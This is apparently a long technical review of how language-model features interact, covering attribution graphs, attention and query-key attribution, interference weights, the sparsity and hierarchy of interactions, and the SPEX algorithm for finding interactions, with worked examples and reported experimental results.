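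The matrices G and U produce the two sets of sums, and D maps their product back to the stream. The Möbius coefficient of inputs j and k is (T_ijk + T_ikj) x_j x_k, so we can calculate it from the weights and the two activations without ablating anything. If we write x as a sum of internal features, we get one weight per pair of features, as in the query-key formula, except that both features are at the same position. A purely bilinear layer has no interactions above order two among its own inputs, though two such layers in sequence can reach order four. The formula is only approximate for ordinary GLUs because they keep the nonlinear function.

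Normalisation makes otherwise unrelated features interact. It divides the residual stream by its size, so adding a large feature shrinks all the existing ones. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions with activations 3 and 4, and a later unit reads only the first. After division by the length of the stream, that unit receives 3/3 = 1 when the first feature is alone and 3/5 = 0.6 when both are present. It receives 0 whenever the first feature is absent, so the interaction is 0.6 - 1 = -0.4.

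### From Dallas to Austin

Finding these operations in a trained model requires following features from one layer to the next. An attribution graph maps how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

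They then hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt and add error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. This makes the input to each feature an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and errors. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had described a similar construction, whose graph can be found with a single forward and backward pass.

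Once the researcher has fixed everything else, the features' own thresholds are the only remaining nonlinearity. Two edges into one feature in a graph therefore show that both sources contribute to it, but we also need to know the threshold to tell whether they interact.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They group the active features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that raises the logits of capital cities. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features and to the "Austin" logit. A direct edge also connects "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut.

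The researchers then intervened in the original model:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" group. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" group and left "Texas" mostly unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" itself led to completions that were not capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

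The replacement experiment is the most convincing of these because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not explain why changing the intermediate state makes the model output the new state's capital. The other interventions set features to a negative multiple of their usual activation, which is outside the normal range. The technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on internal features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

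None of these experiments measures an interaction as the earlier sections define it. "Texas" could raise the logits of Austin and Houston by 1 each, and "capital" could do the same for Austin and Sacramento. Austin would then be the top answer because its two increases add up to 2, and inhibiting either group would still change the answer in a sensible way. To establish an interaction in the logit, we would also need the logit's value with both groups inhibited.

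Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter. Across a wider set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first. Their simplified model predicted the effects of an intervention fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over later layers. They suspect that the frozen normalisation explains much of the error in the size of these effects.

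### What a fixed attention pattern hides

Holding attention fixed removes the query-key product and the softmax from the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made the graph essentially useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why an attention head attended to that word.

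Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by calculating how much each head contributed to each edge, then using QK attribution to list the feature pairs that contribute to that head's score. To avoid counting every chain of heads across many layers, they place sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. But edges through MLPs are then no longer exactly linear, so they may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt being studied.

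In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the earlier "Sally", but only when calculating attention scores. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This effect required changing 3% to 10% of all heads. When the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because some heads otherwise compensate when others stop attending. Ablating pairs of heads can measure such redundancy directly.

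One attention head can use several pairs of features at once. In a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" at the current position interacted with features for "the token after Mary" at the earlier position. "Name of aunt/uncle" features at the two positions also interacted. Interactions between the two groups, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak.

A question about bananas shows a joint effect more directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of attention heads attends more strongly when the colour and the fruit match, and another set does so when they conflict. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention scores of the first set and lowers those of the second, while "banana" and "red" does the opposite. The researchers had expected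 the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one stated, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in the query inputs of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly for the statement 18+5=23 and the version with 6 in place of 5. Here the effect of one word on the attention score depends on the other, but the researchers did not report an interaction index for the final answer.

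QK attribution still leaves the softmax unexplained, since a head may attend to one token mainly because the other tokens' scores are low. The necessary terms are available for every position, but researchers have to search for them by hand. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one head's score has 10,000 feature pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* can shorten these lists by dividing the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, with high scores where query and key features align.

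### Feed-forward design changes where features combine

Transformers with different designs can divide the same task differently between attention and MLPs. Smithline and Mascioli trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, one digit at a time. They compared ordinary MLPs with mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, which split the MLP into four smaller ones and send each token to one of them. Both versions had almost the same total number of parameters.

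The ordinary model and the MoE model both reached 100% accuracy when intact. With the MLP output set to zero, the ordinary model got 11.9% of the digits right, about chance, while the MoE model got 44.3%. A GLU model without experts got 9.7%, so the difference came from splitting the MLP into experts, not from multiplication alone.

The attention and MLP blocks still depended heavily on each other in both designs. With attention removed instead, accuracy was 32.3% for the ordinary model and 16.8% for the MoE model. Since accuracy with both blocks removed can't fall below zero, the synergy between them is at least 100 - 11.9 - 32.3 = 55.8 percentage points in the ordinary model and 38.9 percentage points in the MoE model.

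Several controls help explain the shift towards attention. A model with an unsplit MLP as narrow as one expert retained 23.7% accuracy when the researchers removed the MLP's output, so lower capacity for each token accounts for part of the difference. An MoE model that assigned tokens to experts by a fixed random rule retained 49.1%, which suggests that the shift does not require experts to learn to specialise. Sending each token to two experts reduced the retained accuracy to 18.7%. The results varied considerably between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points for the main MoE result.

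The effect also depends on the task. On addition modulo 113, the MoE model kept 7.5% accuracy without its MLP, while the ordinary model kept 1.3%. On a counting task, every design fell to near chance. Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that these effects would be the same size in large language models. If a similar shift occurs in those models, graphs with fixed attention patterns would miss more of the computation in MoE models.

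GLUs changed the form of the computation more than its location. On modular addition, each neuron in an ordinary MLP tends to respond mainly at one frequency as the sum changes, and that frequency accounted for 34% of the neuron's response on average. GLU models were about as accurate, but the figure was 17%. The structure was still present in combinations of neurons, so analyzing single neurons would have understated what the model had learned. The averages varied a good deal between runs here too.

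### Intended combinations and interference

Some interactions inside a model serve no purpose. Models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so feature directions have to overlap. Suppose two feature directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, and a unit reads the first direction. The first feature, with activation 1, contributes 1, and the second, with activation 2, contributes 0.6. These contributions only add, but if the unit has a threshold of 1.2, it outputs 0 for either feature alone and 0.4 for both, so the overlap creates an accidental AND gate. An ablation test would give the same kind of result for this gate as for a useful one.

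Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the unwanted connections that arise between features when they overlap. They consider identifying these connections either by comparing the model's weights with those it would learn if it had room to represent every feature separately, or by testing whether removing a connection makes the model's predictions worse. In a small model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful connections were consistent across two training runs, while the unwanted ones differed. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

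Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such a connection in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", a word fragment that never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight therefore makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but other paths through the model usually outweigh it.

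They ranked all such weights by their estimated effect on the output distribution. Removing the weakest 70% increased the loss, the error that training minimises, by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. The vast majority of the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but the middle of the ranking contained a mix of helpful and harmful weights.

The same model contains a useful combination that resembles an AND gate. One feature activates at a newline inside repeated blocks of code declarations. Attention supplies about the same evidence of code at newlines and at other whitespace, but the current token contributes a strong negative weight when it is other whitespace. The feature therefore needs both the surrounding code and the newline. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but these are misleading because another path almost cancels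 them.

Measuring how often features are active together can filter out some interference. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each direct weight by a measure of joint activity, which makes the strongest connections easier to interpret. But this can hide inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time as it. Measuring a weight's effect on the loss avoids that problem, but it takes a lot of computation and gives an average over many tokens. Turner and colleagues note that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so a connection that is useful overall can still act as interference on a particular prompt.

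## Why do a few small interactions explain most of an output?

A long prompt has too many possible interactions for any computer to list, but researchers can still study the important ones because the value functions of trained models tend to have three regularities. Sparsity means that only a few interactions are large. Low degree means that the large ones involve few units. Hierarchy means that when a set of units has a large interaction, some of its subsets usually do too. These regularities don't follow from the definition of an interaction, and a value function with random outputs would not have them.

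### Counting the large interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, counted interactions in three language models: OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. Each model predicted the next word of 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. In each passage, the researchers chose ten meaningful words as units, which have 1,024 possible subsets, and left the other words visible. They called a Möbius coefficient large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one in the passage. On average they found 29 large coefficients in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B, and high-order coefficients were usually close to zero. The counts varied widely between passages, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B.

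*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical figure of 50 to 150 AND and OR interactions per prompt. The paper compares pairs of open models on the same prompts. Interactions that appeared in both models with the same sign tended to be of lower order than those that appeared in only one. The positive and negative effects of the unshared interactions largely cancelled, so Lou and colleagues regard them as similar to noise. However, effects that cancel on the full prompt may not cancel when some words are masked, so the unshared interactions can still matter for masked versions of the prompt.

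Butler and colleagues tested inputs longer than ten words, using film reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images with 60 to 85 units (words and image patches). They randomly masked parts of each input, fitted a proxy model to the resulting outputs, converted the proxy to Fourier coefficients and kept only the largest. About 200 coefficients, fewer than one per word for the reviews, predicted the outputs as well as the full set did. However, the full set comes from the proxy, which only approximates the model.

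### Measuring hierarchy

Butler and colleagues define the Direct Subset Rate to measure hierarchy. They list the sets with the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each set on the list, they remove one unit at a time and find the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list. The rate is the average of these fractions.

Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set scores 1 by convention. The sets {1} and {2} also score 1, because removing their only unit leaves the empty set, which is among the four. The pair {1, 3} scores 1/2, because {1} is among the four but {3} is not. The Direct Subset Rate is the average of these scores, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

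The researchers took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX on each until its R² exceeded 0.9. The Direct Subset Rate was above 80% for every value of k they tried.

This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because every set of one unit on the list scores 1 if the empty set is also listed. The empty set often is, since its coefficient is the average output. For example, if a list of 100 sets contains the empty set, 59 single words and 40 pairs, and only one word of each pair is also listed by itself, the rate is still (60 + 20)/100 = 80%.

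The staircase rate is the share of sets on the list that we can build from the empty set by adding one unit at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets on the list whose subsets are *all* on it too. In the four-set example, these rates are 100% and 75%. In the experiment, the staircase rate was nearly 100%, while the strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as k grew. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the staircase result. If a third of the words were on the list, a random pair would include at least one of them only 56% of the time. A comparison with random sets of the same sizes would settle this.

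This test used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Neither model generates text. The evidence for larger models is indirect. A method that relies on hierarchy also predicted the outputs of Llama models better than a linear fit did.

### Conditions that guarantee sparsity

Ren and colleagues prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions. All outputs are relative to the fully masked prompt.

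- No interaction involves more than M units.
- The average output does not fall as more units become visible. This is an average over all masks with the same number of visible units, so a particular word may still lower the output.
- The average output does not shrink too quickly under masking. If the number of visible units drops from m to m', the average must stay above (m'/m)^p times its earlier value, for some constant p. With p = 1, hiding half of the visible words can at most halve the average.

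The proof turns limits on these averages into a limit on the number of large coefficients. An interaction of order k is active in a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the masks that keep m units. If A_k is the sum of all the coefficients of order k, the average output with m units visible is therefore

Σ_k [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] A_k

The last two conditions keep this average between zero and n^p times the average output with one unit visible. These bounds hold for many values of m, so no A_k can be very large.

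If the coefficients of order k have a small sum and mostly the same sign, their absolute values also have a small sum. Each coefficient with absolute value above a threshold τ adds at least τ to that second sum, so there can be at most |A_k|/(τ·|η_k|) of them, where A_k is the sum of the coefficients and η_k is A_k divided by the sum of their absolute values. When η_k is not close to zero, this limit grows roughly as n^p. In the three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5, while the number of possible sets of k units grows roughly as n^k.

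Between 85% and 90% of the passages met the second condition. The others averaged 43 to 80 large interactions, compared with 29 to 51 for those that met it, but this was still far fewer than 1,024. The theoretical limit averaged 198 for OPT-1.3B, 293 for LLaMA-7B and 184 for Aquila-7B, about six times the actual counts.

The theorem explains less than these figures suggest. It assumes low degree instead of deriving it, and in the experiment, with M = 9 and ten words, this assumption excluded only the set of all ten words. The limit also depends on η_k, which researchers can calculate only after finding the interactions. The limit becomes weak when positive and negative coefficients cancel, as Lou and colleagues found for many of the interactions that two models did not share. Still, the theorem does show a connection between sparsity and outputs that change gradually under masking.

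### Why transformers find sensitive functions hard to learn

Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, not the architecture, and they also found it in image classifiers and older recurrent networks. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) develop a separate explanation for low degree, based on the transformer architecture and a quantity called average sensitivity. For a function that takes n bits and outputs 1 or -1, average sensitivity is the average number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone.

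PARITY, which tests whether the number of ones is even, has an average sensitivity of n because every flip changes the answer. MAJORITY, which tests whether ones outnumber zeros, has an average sensitivity of about √n, since a single flip matters only when the count is close. FIRST, which copies the first bit, has an average sensitivity of 1. For any such function,

average sensitivity = Σ_S s·F(S)²

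The squared Fourier coefficients of a function with outputs 1 and -1 add up to 1, so the function's average sensitivity is the average order of its coefficients, weighted by their squares. If average sensitivity is low, most of the weight is on low-order coefficients, which correspond to small sets of inputs.

Highly sensitive functions are hard for transformers because attention averages over many positions. Flipping one of n bits typically changes that average by only about 1/n. For every bit to affect the output decisively, the model has to amplify these small differences, either with large weights or through normalisation, which magnifies differences when it divides by a small number. Small changes to the weights then disrupt the amplification.

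Hahn and Rofin prove that, for very long inputs, even a tiny random change to a model's weights alters its output by a mean squared amount of at least the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length n, apart from a term that shrinks as the model gets wider. This lower bound is close to 1 for PARITY but falls towards zero for MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity grows only in proportion to √n. Weights that compute PARITY therefore sit at steep, isolated low points of the training loss, which training is unlikely to find.

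Their experiments fit this account. They trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. The loss around the PARITY solutions became steeper with input length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude flatter, and its steepness changed little with length. They also trained transformers on random ten-bit functions, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. On the full set of inputs, the learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the difference was larger with less training data.

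The theorem applies to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for the decoders used in most chatbots. It describes the shape of the loss but not the path training takes. It also concerns functions of whole inputs, while a value function concerns masked versions of one prompt, so the theorem applies to value functions only by analogy.

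The result also does not rule out interactions of moderate order. Transformers learn the parity of a few fixed bits well, even in a long input. Learning becomes difficult when the order of the interaction grows with the length of the input, so the theory is compatible with the four-word interaction in the trolley problem.

Writing out intermediate steps also removes the difficulty. A model can compute PARITY by recording the running result after each bit, so each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment, the loss around this solution stayed fairly flat even for inputs of about 300 bits. A model that reasons step by step can therefore produce an answer that depends on every part of the prompt, even though each step involves only small interactions.

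### How larger interactions build on smaller ones

A possible reason for hierarchy is that networks find large interactions more easily when they can build them from smaller ones. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, study functions in which every high-order Fourier coefficient can be reached through a chain of lower-order ones. A simple example, with each variable equal to 1 or -1, is

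x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A learner can first discover that x₁ predicts the output, then that multiplying x₁ by x₂ helps, and then that multiplying the result by x₃ helps further. With 100 variables, it considers 100 candidates at the first step, 99 at the second and 98 at the third, or 297 in total. If the function were x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single variable or pair would correlate with the output, and the learner would have to search directly among 161,700 triples.

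Abbe and colleagues proved that a layer-by-layer training method can learn staircase functions in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Deeper layers combine simpler features into more complex ones. They also found that ResNets, a standard type of network, learned such functions with ordinary gradient descent.

The theorem shows that networks can learn staircase functions, which makes hierarchy in trained models plausible, but it doesn't prove that every function a network learns is a staircase. Hierarchy also varies in strength. With a constant added, the example above has a staircase rate of 100%, but its Direct Subset Rate is only (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/4, or about 71%, because {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are missing.

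### The order in which interactions appear in training

If networks build large interactions from small ones, small ones should appear first. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) reports such a pattern, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* tests for it in several image classifiers, a 3D shape classifier, and the language model BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At several points in training, the researchers extracted AND and OR interactions, kept those with a strength above 3% of the average difference between the outputs for unmasked and fully masked inputs, and compared the total strength at each order.

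Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. In the first phase, medium-order and high-order interactions shrank towards zero while low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of higher and higher order.

The initial pattern probably reveals little about what an untrained network computes, because completely random outputs would produce a similar one. With ten units and such outputs, the expected total strength at order k is proportional to C(10, k)·2^(k/2), which peaks at order six. Training replaces this noise-like pattern with small interactions. The medium-order pattern seems to conflict with Hahn and Rofin's theory, which predicts low average sensitivity in untrained transformers. But the two-phase studies rescale the strengths at each stage, so the pattern could appear even if masking barely changed the output.

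The second phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to grow. Both papers conclude that the later, higher-order interactions are signs of overfitting, meaning they fit the training data but don't carry over to new examples. The timing is consistent with this, but useful higher-order interactions would also appear late if the network had to build them from lower-order ones. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in language models during fine-tuning.

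### Is it the model, the task or the method?

Untrained networks serve as a control. The same kind of masking, fitting and threshold gave a different pattern when applied to them, so the method alone does not produce low-order interactions.

The task also matters. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to compute the parity of ten binary digits and measured p, the constant that describes how quickly the output shrinks under masking. For this network, p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. One of the conditions for sparsity therefore fails badly in the parity network, though they did not report how many large interactions it had.

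Even so, some choices in the method make the results look sparser. In the experiments with language models, Ren and colleagues discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the" or had low confidence. They also shortened the list of coefficients by letting each output deviate, as Li and Zhang did. Ren and colleagues allowed a deviation of up to 4% of the difference between the full and fully masked outputs. A pair's coefficient combines four outputs, so it could shift by at most 16% of that difference, while a five-word coefficient combines 32 outputs and could shift by more than the whole difference. The adjustment is reasonable because noise grows quickly with order in the Möbius basis, but it can also remove genuine high-order interactions. Counting the interactions with and without the adjustment would show how much it matters.

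Random masks also make AND interactions among many words hard to detect. Suppose one word adds 1 to the score, and ten other words together add another 1 only when all ten are visible. If each word has an even chance of being masked, all ten are visible in only one mask out of 1,024. An explanation that includes only the single word would have an R² above 99% but account for only half of the full prompt's score. A high R² on random masks therefore shows that small interactions explain the model's behaviour on heavily masked text, which may differ from its behaviour on the original. In this example, testing masks that hide only a few words would reveal the missing interaction.

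Sparsity also depends on the choice of basis. The following table gives the number of non-zero coefficients, including that of the empty set, for some functions of ten units.

| Function | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients | Highest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten units | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| AND of all ten | 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| OR of all ten | 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Parity of all ten | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |

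Parity has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient, so it is as sparse as possible in that basis. But that coefficient belongs to the full set of inputs, so parity violates low degree and hierarchy. In the Möbius basis, all its coefficients are non-zero and they reach 1,024 in size, although the output is always 1 or -1. The Fourier coefficients of the AND function are all 1/1,024 in size, so a short Fourier explanation would leave them out. Ren and colleagues also list periodic functions, such as the sine of a sum, among those with many non-zero Möbius coefficients.

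A function can be sparse and have fairly low degree without being hierarchical. Butler and colleagues constructed one from ten random sets of five units, with no coefficients for any smaller subsets of those sets. Their proxy model, which relies on hierarchy, fitted it poorly.

Ordinary text seldom requires functions like parity. Negation comes closest, since each additional "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but writers rarely use more than two together. A model does need parity when a user asks whether a long string contains an even number of ones. If it answers correctly in a single step, an explanation made of small interactions should have an R² near zero on new strings.

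## How can important interactions be found without testing every combination?

If only about a hundred interactions matter in a prompt, finding them should not require measuring millions, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Most methods list every candidate interaction up to a chosen order and estimate a score for each. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) instead combines many candidates in each measurement and then works out which of them are large.

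### The cost of listing every candidate

Researchers usually compute Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf by regression, with one coefficient for each set of up to k units. For k = 3, there are 1,350 such sets with 20 units, 166,750 with 100 units and more than 166 million with 1,000. Ordinary regression needs at least as many model runs as coefficients. The LASSO can use fewer runs because it favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero, but it still requires storing a table with a column for every candidate set. With 100 units, k = 3 and 30,000 model runs, the table has about 5 billion entries.

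SHAP-IQ scores interactions without regression by averaging the outputs of randomly masked prompts. Each output gets a weight and sign that depend on the set being scored, so every model run contributes to every score. Thies and colleagues describe the method as fast but inaccurate. For Shapley interactions of order k (two or more) among n units, their upper bound on the variance of this kind of estimate grows as n^(k-1) divided by the number of runs. Going from 20 units to 200 would take 10 times as many runs for pairs, and 100 times as many for triples, to keep the same bound. KernelSHAP-IQ, which uses regression, is more accurate, but they say it needs an impractical number of runs.

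Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at about 20 units, though it depends on the order of the interactions. In their experiments, fourth-order regression was feasible for film reviews of up to 15 words, third-order for up to 31 and second-order for up to 63.

### Masks that sort interactions into bins

SPEX starts with b random masks, each keeping about half of the units. It combines these base masks in every possible way to get 2^b masks in total. Combining two masks means keeping the units that exactly one of them keeps.

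The researcher runs the model on these masks and applies the Fourier formula to the resulting outputs alone. All 2ⁿ masks would give one coefficient for each set of units, but 2^b masks give only 2^b totals, each the sum of many sets' coefficients. Engineers call this mixing "aliasing". Each total can be thought of as a bin, and a set's bin depends on whether the set shares an odd or even number of units with each base mask.

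With 100 units and b = 8, there are 256 bins, and each holds the coefficients of about 2^92 sets. When the value function is sparse, nearly all of those coefficients are close to zero, so many bins contain just one large coefficient. The total of each such bin is close to its large coefficient.

In an invented example with four units, the value function's only non-zero Fourier coefficients are F(∅) = 4, F({3}) = -1 and F({1, 3}) = 2. The researcher does not know these coefficients. The base masks keep {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Combining them gives four masks, which keep nothing, {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {1, 4}. The model's outputs for these masks are 5, 1, 5 and 1, respectively.

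One bin contains the four sets that share an odd number of units with {1, 2} and an even number with {2, 4}. Its total is (5 - 1 + 5 - 1)/4 = 2, but the total alone does not show which of the four sets the 2 belongs to.

### Shifts that identify the set

To find out which coefficients involve a given unit, SPEX flips that unit in every mask, masking it where it was kept and keeping it where it was masked, and the researcher runs the model again. The flip reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains the unit and leaves the others unchanged.

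| Bin | Sets in the bin | No shift | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | ∅, {3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3,4} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| odd, even | {1}, {1,3}, {2,4}, {2,3,4} | 2 | -2 | 2 | -2 | 2 |
| even, odd | {4}, {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | {2}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {1,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "odd, even" bin, the four flips give the signs -, +, -, +. The set therefore contains units 1 and 3 but not 2 or 4, so F({1, 3}) = 2. If the coefficient were negative, we would check whether each flip changed the sign of the unshifted total.

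By contrast, the total of the "even, even" bin rises from 3 to 5 when unit 3 flips. If a bin contains only one coefficient, flipping a unit can change only the sign of its total, so this bin must contain at least two coefficients.

### Subtracting what has been found

SPEX separates overlapping coefficients by repeating the procedure with new base masks, which sort the same sets into different bins. Suppose the new base masks keep {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The empty set is now the only one with a non-zero coefficient in its bin. That bin's total is 4 under every shift, so F(∅) = 4. The sets {3} and {1, 3} now share a bin, whose total is -1 + 2 = 1.

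The algorithm then subtracts each coefficient it has found from every bin that contains it. Subtracting 4 from the "even, even" bin leaves -1, which becomes +1 only when unit 3 flips, so F({3}) = -1. Subtracting 2 from the shared bin in the new group also leaves -1, which matches that value. This is a form of message passing. Each bin yields a candidate coefficient, and the algorithm averages the candidates for the same set, subtracts the average from the bins that contain it, and repeats until it finds no new coefficients.

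The example saves little work, because the two groups together use 14 of the 16 possible masks. The full prompt is not among those 14, but the recovered coefficients still correctly predict its score as 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

SPEX uses three groups of masks. If 100 large coefficients are spread evenly at random over 256 bins, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in a given group, and about a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three groups, before any subtraction. With 370 large coefficients, the 97% figure falls to about 55%, and the algorithm depends much more on subtraction.

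### Replacing n shifts with about t log n

Flipping one unit at a time would take 1,000 shifts for a 1,000-word prompt. Flipping many units at once takes far fewer shifts, and the sign then changes if the set contains an odd number of the flipped units.

If every set had just one word, ten shifts would be enough to identify it among 1,000 words. We would number the words in binary, and each shift would flip every word whose number has a 1 in a particular position. The ten signs would then give the binary digits of the word's number.

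For larger sets, SPEX uses a BCH code, a standard tool for correcting errors in digital communication. The code adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can work out which digits changed in transmission, as long as at most t did. In SPEX, the units in the unknown set correspond to the changed digits, and the signs correspond to the check results. About t·log₂(n) shifts are enough to identify any set of up to t units, and the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm does this without searching through the candidates.

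In practice, the many small coefficients in a bin can push a total across zero, making its sign wrong. Kang and colleagues show that decoding succeeds when the number of units in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Their choice of t = 5 allows two wrong signs for a three-word set and none for a five-word set. To improve on this, SPEX also tries flipping the least certain signs, those where the shifted total is close to zero.

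Two checks then guard against false discoveries. The decoded set must belong in the bin where the algorithm found it. When b = 8, a random set has a 1 in 256 chance of passing this check. The bin's totals must also correlate strongly with the pattern of signs that the set would produce. The algorithm estimates the coefficient by reversing the signs that the set should have flipped and averaging the totals.

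### The number of model runs

With C groups of masks, the number of runs is roughly

C · 2^b · t · log₂(n)

Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, so this is 3,840·log₂(n).

| Units | Runs by the formula | Runs in the experiments | Sets of up to three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,512 | 31,488 | 166,750 |
| 1,000 | 38,269 | 43,008 | 166,667,500 |

The actual numbers are higher because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. A code of length 2^m - 1 uses 5m check digits, which leaves 2^m - 1 - 5m for the units. With m = 7, the code fits only 92 units, so 100 units need m = 8 and therefore 40 shifts. Each group also needs an unshifted set of runs, which makes 41 sets per group and 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs in total. For 1,000 units, m is 11.

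Ten times as many units therefore need only about 37% more runs. At ten runs a second, 43,008 runs take about 72 minutes, while testing every triple once would take more than six months. SPEX also chooses all its masks in advance, so the runs can happen in parallel.

SPEX has no theoretical guarantee of finding the right interactions, so the evidence that it does is experimental. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work and say that the earlier algorithm they adapted failed on every problem in their paper.

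### How well the recovered interactions predict outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For Sentiment, they split 160 film reviews into words and used a fine-tuned DistilBERT to classify each review as positive or negative. For the two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 examples each. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and they split these inputs into sentences. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, and they split these inputs into words.

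The experiments compared SPEX with three marginal methods (LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values) and three interaction indices (Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor). Each method was fitted to a fixed number of masked prompts and then used to predict the outputs for 10,000 new random masks. The following table gives the average R² for some of the lengths tested. A dash means no interaction index was feasible.

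| Dataset and number of units | SPEX | Best marginal method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |

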